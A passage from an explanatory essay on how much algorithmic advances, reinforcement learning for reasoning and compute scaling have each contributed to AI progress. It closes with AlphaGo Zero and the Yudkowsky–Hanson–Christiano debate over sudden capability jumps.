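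A tenfold gain equals 1.6 years of compute growth. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, or less than about seven weeks of growth.

Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models. On most of the others, scores rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models did little better on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing, but much better at mathematics. They suspect that the ease of checking answers explains much of this, although reasoning models also did better on some open-ended tasks. Benchmarks tend to consist of questions with clear answers, where this training works best, so a tenth probably understates the share of real work that doesn't benefit.

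The pairing of models is the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may include improvements over Claude 3.5 Sonnet besides reasoning training, and these would count towards the gain. Ho and Berg had too few data points to repeat the analysis for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok models, and they couldn't repeat it for Google's Gemini because nobody outside Google has good estimates of its compute.

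The curve itself may make the estimate too low. Newer models in a series have better algorithms as well as more compute, but the fit attributes the whole improvement to compute. This overstates the effect of compute, so a given score seems to require less of it than it does. Errors in the score also matter more near the top of the scale. On the same example curve, raising a score from 95% to 97% takes three times the compute, so a couple of leaked test questions could triple the estimated gain.

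### Better training or longer thinking

Reasoning models write far more before they answer, so each answer takes more compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can work with or without an "extended thinking" mode, so Ho and Berg used it to separate the effect of training from that of test-time compute. They attributed the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 without extended thinking to training, and the further improvement with extended thinking to test-time compute. The two contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10 would mean a factor of about 3 from each.

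Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking. Turning extended thinking on multiplied its output by another factor of 10 to 20. Ho and Berg acknowledge that some of what they count as the effect of training is therefore also the effect of longer thinking.

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used the same Epoch AI data to correct for this. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and they lay close to a straight line. He then measured how far below the line Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell. That distance is the benefit of the training when both models write equally long answers, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more.

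| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord concluded that most of the gain from reinforcement learning has come from the additional computation it makes useful. The straight line cannot continue forever, since scores stop at 100%, but an S-shaped curve gave him the same result.

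Ord and Epoch AI differ partly because Ho and Berg divide up equivalent training compute, while Ord divides up percentage points. A more basic difficulty is that the gains from reinforcement learning and from longer thinking depend on each other. In an earlier article, Epoch AI points out that models with modest post-training, such as the original GPT-4, gain little from being told to think for longer. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same number of tokens would probably not have produced the 28-point gain on MATH, so the gain should not be credited to training or thinking time alone.

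The distinction still affects forecasts, because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers with every use. If a model needs 30 times as many tokens to perform at its best, the same computers can run about a thirtieth as many copies at that level. An ability that depends on longer answers is available immediately but expensive to use widely at first.

### Comparing trained and base models over many attempts

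Because reinforcement learning strengthens only responses the model already sometimes produces, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by letting each model try every problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

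The invented figures below show how training can raise a model's success rate on the first attempt but lower it over many attempts. The test has two problems, and training made the model much better at the easy one and slightly worse at the hard one.

| Model | Easy problem, one attempt | Hard problem, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
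| Trained | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared published base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models always scored higher with one attempt, in one case by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its score over 256 attempts fell.

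They also checked whether the trained models were solving problems in new ways. On AIME, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have written them itself. Some of the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems were long and included second thoughts, habits that DeepSeek credits to reinforcement learning.

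With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. These samples are tiny, but the programming results support the findings, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

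Yue and colleagues got a different result for distillation. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's written reasoning outperformed its base model however many attempts the two were given. Examples from a stronger model can apparently teach a small model something it would not learn from its own attempts.

These results show that the trained models in the study improved mostly in reliability. The results are weaker evidence about the most capable models, which had much more reinforcement learning than the open models tested. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually let a model surpass its base model. Solving a problem once in 128 attempts is of limited use unless something can identify the correct attempt. A program can do that for a coding test, but a student checking an unfamiliar proof may not be able to.

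Studies that used very few examples also point towards elicitation. In 2025 Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model with reinforcement learning on a single problem, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the result of training on about 1,200 problems. One problem cannot contain much mathematics, so the model must have learned most of what it used in pretraining, which had concentrated on mathematical text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models, and it beat o1-preview on AIME 2024. Their method was closer to distillation than to reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the ability came from the base model or from Gemini.

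Researchers still disagree in 2026 about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new capabilities. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* argues that it only selects among things the model can already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, in which developers choose the order of the problems. This is plausible because of how GRPO works. It gets no signal from a problem that the model never solves, but practice on easier problems could raise the model's success rate on the harder one until GRPO has a signal to learn from.

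### How far reinforcement learning can scale

OpenAI's o3, released four months after the full version of o1, showed that the first reasoning models left much room for improvement. OpenAI said that o3 had ten times as much training compute as o1, which Epoch AI takes to mean compute for reinforcement learning alone. The Decoder reports that Nat McAleese of OpenAI attributed o3's better performance to this increase. Khatri and colleagues describe a similar leap between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

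Developers could make these increases because reinforcement learning initially used so little compute. If it uses 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the combined total by only a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies that total by about 3.5, and the one after that by about 8. At one tenfold increase every four months, reinforcement learning would go from 3.75% of pretraining compute to matching it in under six months.

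In 2025 Epoch AI forecast on similar grounds that growth in this kind of training could slow within about a year. Once the training used as much compute as the largest training runs, its compute could grow only as fast as theirs, about fourfold a year instead of tenfold every few months. Epoch AI also warned that there might not be enough suitable problems, that the training might not carry over to work that is harder to check, and that the experiments behind each run might cost more than the run itself. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that all companies were still spending small amounts on this stage but were working to raise them to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

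At least one company reached the point Epoch AI described, and did so on schedule. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. Other leading developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders cannot tell when each reached that point or how much of the progress since then came from reinforcement learning.

The first careful measurements of how the method scales came later in 2025. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on models with 8 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for the share of problems solved, R, after an amount of compute C:

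R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training and A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose the model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The score reaches 40% after 2,000 hours, 56% after 20,000 and 59.6% after 200,000, so the last 180,000 hours add far less than the first 2,000.

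Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly predicted its score at 100,000. This extrapolation was much shorter than those behind the largest estimates for the transformer, but the researchers could check it.

Many popular refinements changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling without raising the ceiling much. An exception was a fix for a rounding problem. The software that generates responses and the software that trains on them round numbers slightly differently, which distorts the ratio ρ. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Extra compute alone could not achieve scores above 52%, so the fix's compute-equivalent gain is undefined for those scores. Khatri and colleagues also found that, as in pretraining, some methods that do better in short runs do worse in long ones.

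The ceiling applies to one model and one set of about 53,000 problems, which the model practiced repeatedly. A larger model reached a higher ceiling, and new problems might raise it too. The shape of the curve is also unsettled. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) proposes a power law, based on 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, while Khatri and colleagues found that the S-shaped curve fitted their own runs more reliably. Both studies trained models mainly on mathematics with checkable answers, so neither establishes how reinforcement learning scales on work that a program can't check.

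## How the gains compare with scaling

At a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, training compute rises tenfold about every twenty months. On the tests where they helped, most of the changes described so far gave about the same gain as a tenfold increase in compute, or a smaller one. The table lists each gain and the years of compute growth needed to match it.

| Change | Year | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of applying it | Years of compute growth |
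|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 9.6 (4.3 to 34.5) on next-word prediction; 77 to 352 by extrapolation | A new pretraining run | 1.6 (1.0 to 2.5); 3.1 to 4.2 |
| Four refinements to the transformer | 2017 to 2023 | 1.3 to 2.7 on next-word prediction | A new pretraining run | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 3.7 on next-word prediction, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | A new pretraining run | 0.9 |
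| Better pretraining data | 2019 to 2025 | 12.0 on ten fairly easy tests | A new pretraining run | 1.8 |
| Instruction tuning and human feedback | 2022 | None on many tests; over 130 on three; over 3,900 on following instructions | 1.8% of pretraining compute, plus human labor | 0 to 5.9 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2022 | 1.2 to 2.0 on seven mostly general tests; about 9 on school mathematics; over 67 on joining letters | No training; up to ten times the compute per answer | 0.1 to 0.5; 1.6; over 3.0 |
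| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 2024 | About 10 (1 to 100) on mathematics and science | 3.75% of pretraining compute for R1-Zero; much longer answers | 1.6 (0 to 3.3) |

The transformer's figure of 9.6 comes from the conference version of the paper by Ho and colleagues, who had earlier estimated 7.2. The paper's conclusion still gives the older range of 3 to 46.

The changes differ more in the compute they require than in size. Using the transformer required pretraining a new model, while chain-of-thought prompting works on an existing model and only requires longer answers. Smaller techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed vary in the same way. A verifier that picks the best of 100 attempted solutions gave a gain of more than 26 on school mathematics. Training it took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer then took about 200 times as much compute as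 before. An agent program that let GPT-3.5 test and revise its own code made it outperform GPT-4 with a basic prompt. This was a gain of more than 10, and it took about 80 times the compute per answer. Davidson and colleagues find that larger gains tend to require more compute, either for additional training or in use.

### Why the gains cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the gains from the transformer (9.6), Chinchilla (3.7), instruction tuning (130), chain-of-thought prompting (9) and reinforcement learning (10) gives about 416,000, equal to nine years of compute growth. That product does not describe performance on any test, because the first two figures are for next-word prediction, the 130 is for truthfulness and summaries, and the last two are for mathematics and science. The gain from a single technique can also vary widely between datasets. Davidson and colleagues report that giving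 a model a database of text to look things up in was worth 43 times the compute on one next-word dataset and almost nothing on two others.

Some of the gains also overlap. Reinforcement learning for reasoning trains a model to write out its steps, so its gain includes much of what a step-by-step prompt would add, and prompting such a model this way now helps little. The models that Epoch AI used as a baseline for reasoning models had already been instruction-tuned, and chat models of that generation often wrote out their working unprompted.

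Each gain depends on the model it was measured on. Chain-of-thought prompting made the 8-billion-parameter PaLM worse at school mathematics, and reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing about problems it never solves. Multiplying gains together assumes that each change helps by the same factor whatever changes came before it. For changes to pretraining, Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain only about a third as large as the product of the separate gains. Multiplying could also underestimate the combined gain. Reinforcement learning for reasoning would probably do little for a model that could not already write a passable chain of thought, so it and chain-of-thought prompting may help more together than apart.

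### The split between algorithms and compute

One way to avoid the multiplication problem is to measure all pretraining progress at once. Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard text collections. Most of the results came from about 200 research papers, and the team ran 25 of the evaluations itself. About 230 of the models had a known date, size and amount of training data.

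Their starting point was the formula that Hoffmann's team had fitted to its own training runs, in which loss depends on the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. They replaced both with effective quantities that grow with the calendar. For data, this is

D_eff = D × exp(g × (Y − Y₀))

where D is the number of tokens, Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year and g is the rate of progress. If g were 0.7, a model trained on ten billion tokens in 2021 would do as well as one trained on twenty billion in 2020. Parameters have their own rate. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two rates add up to the rate at which algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given loss.

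Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 versions of this model and tested each on results left out of the fitting. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halves every 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3). Pooling the versions gives 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 that the paper calls 95% in one place and 90% in another. The published summary rounds this to about 8 months, with a range of 2 to 22, equivalent to a 1.5-fold to 64-fold reduction in compute per year. An earlier summary gave a range of 5 to 14 months.

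Extrapolating the pooled rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Over the same period, the compute used in large training runs grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, compute accounts for about 58% of the combined growth.

Ho and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the improvement between pairs of models, averaging over the orders in which the factors could be added. By this measure, more parameters and data account for 60% to 95% of the gains and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The algorithmic share shrinks over time. It is 44% from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, 24% from the same 2012 network to GPT-3, and 7% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues suggest that spending on compute outpaced the improvement in algorithms.

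The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues report that they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, which they expected because nobody in 2014 trained a model with the compute of 2023. They also looked for later models that matched two particular older ones, and found that the compute needed halved every 11.7 months for one and every 16.6 months for the other. These rates are about 2.0-fold and 1.7-fold a year, well below their headline rate, though each estimate is based on only a handful of models.

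### Whitfill's objection

Their method credits the calendar with whatever scale does not explain, and this can go wrong if laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sets out the problem with a simplified equation in which only data matters:

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year·(Y − Y₀) − β·ε

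L is the loss, β measures how much additional data helps, and β_year measures how much a later date helps. The estimated rate of progress is β_year/β, the amount of additional data that one year is worth. The last term, ε, is how much better a laboratory's algorithms are than is typical that year. Nobody outside the laboratory can observe ε, so the statistical fit leaves it out.

If laboratories with unusually good algorithms feel less need to collect data, the dataset will contain models that did surprisingly well on little data. The fit will then underestimate the effect of data, giving too small a β, and dividing by it will make progress look too fast. If the laboratories with the most data also have the best algorithms, the fit will attribute gains from their algorithms to data, and progress will look too slow. Whitfill finds both possibilities plausible and does not claim to know which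 is right.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated data using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between good algorithms and large datasets was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on the assumed differences between laboratories, and Whitfill warns against taking them too seriously.

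Whitfill roughly guesses that progress is overstated about ninefold, because β was around 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' data. If the growth rate is nine times too high, the compute needed halves every six years, not every eight months.

The ninefold figure is poor evidence of a large error, because the exponents being compared describe different quantities. The experiments measure how data affects the part of the loss that training can remove, while Ho and colleagues' preferred equation has no irreducible loss, so it describes the total loss. If a fifth of the loss is removable, an exponent of 0.37 on that part is equivalent to about 0.07 on the total. The effect of calendar time would shrink in the same proportion, so the ratio of the two effects, and therefore the estimated rate of progress, would stay roughly the same. Ho and colleagues report that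 adding an irreducible loss did not change their halving times in practice. The concern about laboratories' choices remains, and it applies to nearly every estimate that relies on published models. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers set the compute and the algorithm themselves.

### Rebuilding the total from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues did this on a small scale and then tried to reconstruct the historical total. They multiplied three factors at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

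| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the refinements they tested | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. The first two changes, which depend on scale, together make up 88% of the logarithmic gain. Gundlach and colleagues reached this total by multiplying some separately measured gains, but they scaled down the refinements to allow for the overlap they had found.

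Their total of 3,360 is smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. They suggest that better data, improved tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), errors in their exponents and a long tail of untested ideas might explain the gap. Literature estimates, which they left out as too uncertain, put the gains at a factor of up to 3 for data and 1.68 for tokenizers. Including both could raise the total to about 17,000 and nearly close the gap.

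However, the two totals cover different periods. Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000 covers 2014 to 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues describe theirs as covering 2012 to 2023, at about 2.1-fold a year. At 2.83-fold a year, the rate they quote for Ho and colleagues, eleven years would give about 93,000, and the gap would be nearly 28-fold. Neither figure is precise enough to show whether the reconstruction succeeds, because modest changes to the fitted exponents moved the total from 485 to 35,860.

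Some sources quote larger gains from an earlier version of the same paper. Forethought cites a 21,400-fold gain, and Epoch AI cites a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. According to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the earlier version extrapolated to 2025 compute levels instead of 2023 levels. Its figures are larger because the transformer's estimated advantage grows with compute.

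The line between algorithms and scale is hard to draw because an algorithm's gain can grow with compute. The transformer's estimated gain more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2023 levels of compute. Developers only had to buy more chips to get this increase, but they would not have got it if they had still been training LSTMs. A method that tracks efficiency by date counts the increase as algorithmic progress, but a critic could equally call it a return on compute.

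Using the earlier version, Forethought estimates that if every model had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been about 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the smaller gain still comes from the transformer. For models trained with 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate total progress at about 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold gain computer hardware would make in ten years if its efficiency doubled every two.

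### Annual rates of software progress

Later estimates mostly cover what Epoch AI calls software progress, which includes better data as well as better algorithms, and in some cases post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that agree closely. Epoch AI's figure of eight months per halving is equivalent to about threefold a year, Dario Amodei's 2025 guess was about fourfold, and a study of prices for open models found about threefold. Estimates in broader surveys agree much less closely.

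The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of intelligence tests and, at each score level, finds the models that used less training compute than any before them. A line through these models shows how fast the required compute fell at that level. Averaging the rates across levels with subjective weights gives about 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. For the following year, the author expected 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

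Epoch AI collected this estimate along with its own and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, all from 2025. The table adds the two rates based on experiments with small models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in required compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast (Patel and Han) | Pretraining recipes and data, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023, by extrapolation | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 |
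| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 study | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, including post-training, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 for the following year |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are not comparable, because Patel and Han's covers only the noise in their experiment, while the range for Gundlach and colleagues comes from converting their figures of 485 and 35,860 into annual rates.

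Catch-up progress is faster than progress at the frontier because followers can learn from published methods and train on a stronger model's output. The estimates are also fragile. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training compute Grok 4 used. Extrapolated to a year, that gain would be 5^12, or about 244-million-fold.

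Epoch AI's figure of 10-fold a year is an informal guess by Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, who holds it loosely. He doubts that better algorithms alone could produce that rate. It implies a gain of about a million-fold over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models are not very different in design. He tentatively attributes the rest of the gain to better data and to improvements that depend on scale. As a more direct check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and did substantially better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. That comparison implies a gain of about 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

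Whether compute or software has contributed more to progress depends on which estimate is right. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3-fold annual software progress would make software about 44% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. A 10-fold rate would make it 62%. Across Epoch AI's range of 2-fold to 50-fold, software's share runs from about a third to nearly three quarters.

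### Jumps at the frontier

Two long-running measures can show whether one change made the best models jump ahead of their earlier trend, which none of these rates shows. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

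Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch AI's September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has held. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) finds that the time horizon doubled about every 196 days across all models since 2019 and every 89 days among models since 2024.

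The table shows how many months each later model was ahead of the slower trend, using AI Impacts' method and starting from GPT-4. The slower trend is 8 points a year for the index and one doubling every 196 days for the time horizon.

| Model | Released | Capabilities Index | Months ahead | Time horizon | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 0 | 3.5 minutes | 0 |
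| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 4 | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | | | 60 minutes | 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 8 | 214 minutes | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | | | 320 minutes | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | | about 12 hours | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 21 | | |

Both measures show a small lead that keeps growing, as it would if the slope had become steeper. A single jump would have put the first reasoning models well ahead at once, and the lead would then have stayed about the same. No model comes close to AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. The leads are rough estimates. GPT-4 may have been ahead of trend, and the 196-day rate already includes the fast recent years, so the lead over the older pace is probably larger. In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%, which would reduce the lead by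 about two months. METR also regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the time horizon is not very informative for models released since the spring of 2026.

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the steeper slope. Forethought says reinforcement learning on chains of thought was probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years, and Patel and Han say many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. The timing fits, but only loosely, because o1-preview came out five months after the break that Epoch AI found in its index.

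A one-time tenfold gain is too small to explain the index's lead over the earlier trend. It would be worth about eleven months of progress at the earlier combined rate of compute and algorithms, but by September 2026 the index was about 21 months ahead. Reinforcement learning could still account for the difference if its benefits kept growing as developers gave it more compute. In that case, one idea would have sped up progress for several years, because developers needed that long to scale it up.

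If that were the whole explanation, though, progress should have slowed once reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, a point xAI said it had reached by July 2025. Yet the index rose 17 points in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, about the same pace as before. Other developers may have reached that point later, or better data and larger pretraining runs may have taken over. The index may also overstate how capable reasoning models are, because benchmarks favor questions with checkable answers.

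## Whether the cases support sudden, insight-driven jumps

No frontier language model has been as much as two years ahead of the earlier trend, but programs for the board game Go have. Between October 2015 and October 2017, DeepMind's programs went from beating the European champion to playing far better than any human. The last of them, AlphaGo Zero, was simpler than its predecessors, and Yudkowsky considers it evidence that a better design alone can produce very fast gains in ability.

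### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in March 2016, used two neural networks. One proposed moves, and was trained first on games between human experts and then by reinforcement learning. The other estimated which side was winning. A search procedure used both networks to look ahead, and also played many games quickly to the end, called rollouts, to see which side tended to win.

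Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe a simpler program. AlphaGo Zero has one network and no rollouts. It sees only the stones on the board, while earlier versions also used features that engineers had designed by hand. It studies no human games and learns only by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Its training repeats four steps:

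1. The network looks at a position and gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win.
2. A search tries 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by those numbers, and produces new move probabilities π from how often it explored each move.
3. The program picks a move using π and plays on until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss:

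loss = (z − v)² − Σ π·log p + c·‖θ‖²

The first term improves the estimate of who will win, the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. Suppose the network gives a corner move a probability of 0.1, but the search keeps finding good positions after it and uses half its simulations on that move. Training then raises the network's probability towards 0.5. The next search starts from that better guess and can find even better moves.

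After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days. The table gives each program's Elo rating. A player with a 200-point lead in Elo wins about 75% of games. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

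| Program | Known for | Used human games | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beating the European champion, October 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beating Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beating top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beating AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

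AlphaGo Master used the new algorithm and network design but kept the human games and hand-made features. It was 1,119 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, while AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points stronger, so most of the improvement came before DeepMind dropped human knowledge. Silver and colleagues also tested parts of the design separately. Switching to a residual network added more than 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Residual networks came from image recognition, so a good part of the gain came from borrowing an existing idea.

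The program needed four chips to play but far more to train. In the first three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts around 200 moves, that is about twelve years of playing time, enough to keep about 1,500 four-chip machines busy for three days. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the falling hardware needs of successive versions first to better chips and only later to better algorithms.

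### Yudkowsky and Hanson on Go

Robin Hanson, an economist, debated Yudkowsky in 2008 about how advanced AI would arrive. Hanson expected many firms to improve it gradually, sharing tools and building up knowledge of particular fields, while Yudkowsky expected one system to pull ahead quickly. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo Zero supports his view. Hanson had treated accumulated knowledge as a barrier to rapid gains, yet AlphaGo Zero played better without using centuries of human Go knowledge. DeepMind also did this alone, without a market of suppliers selling it specialized components. In about two years, Go programs went from never seriously threatening a professional to being far out of reach, and none redesigned itself along the way.

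Yudkowsky accepts that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general intelligence. He also admits that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool of a kind computer science has produced for decades. Sorting methods and linear regression are also simple and superhuman at what they do. In his experience, broadly useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, so one more tool is weak evidence of how far AI is from general ability. He thought the best evidence would be how complex the strongest broad systems turn out to be.

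Language models have since weakened that reply. One transformer trained on text can translate, write programs and answer science questions, and its basic design is no more complicated than AlphaGo Zero's. Hanson's prediction that no team would get very far ahead of the others has held up better. DeepSeek published a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after o1-preview came out.

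### How far ahead of the trend Go was

Christiano explains the jump in Go by saying that hardly anyone had been trying to build strong Go programs. In a second 2021 transcript, with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he calculated that DeepMind had got 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in about five years.

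AI Impacts uses the same method, and 11 years is above its ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. Christiano thought that at least two of those years came from using more hardware during play, and that ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences between the strongest programs. He started the discussion at about six years and, after working through the numbers, settled on a best guess of ten.

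Christiano first counted Go progress in handicap stones, which made Yudkowsky suspect that someone had looked for a measure that would make AlphaGo's jump seem predictable in hindsight. Christiano answered that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed Elo difference, and that the graph of past progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

Christiano concedes that if AI's ability to improve AI rose the way the strength of Go programs did, it would rise extremely fast. He expects this not to happen, because big jumps become much rarer as a technology becomes more important and more people work on it. Chess fits his view, since it attracted much more effort than Go and its ratings show no jump of more than ten years' progress.

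Two examples cannot establish a rule, however, and in Go the effect of low investment is hard to separate from that of new ideas. DeepMind brought a better algorithm to a neglected problem along with a large budget, many engineers and thousands of chips. Spending the same money on the methods of 2012 would presumably have produced some of the ten years of progress.

### What GPT-3 showed

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky asked Christiano how he would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether any such measure would capture the qualitative change that many people said they felt. Christiano wanted to discuss a particular use of the models, and added that OpenAI had spent about a hundred times as much on GPT-3 as on GPT-2 and that GPT-3 was "still really dumb". Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations on the road, which is worth almost nothing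 because nobody can let it drive alone.

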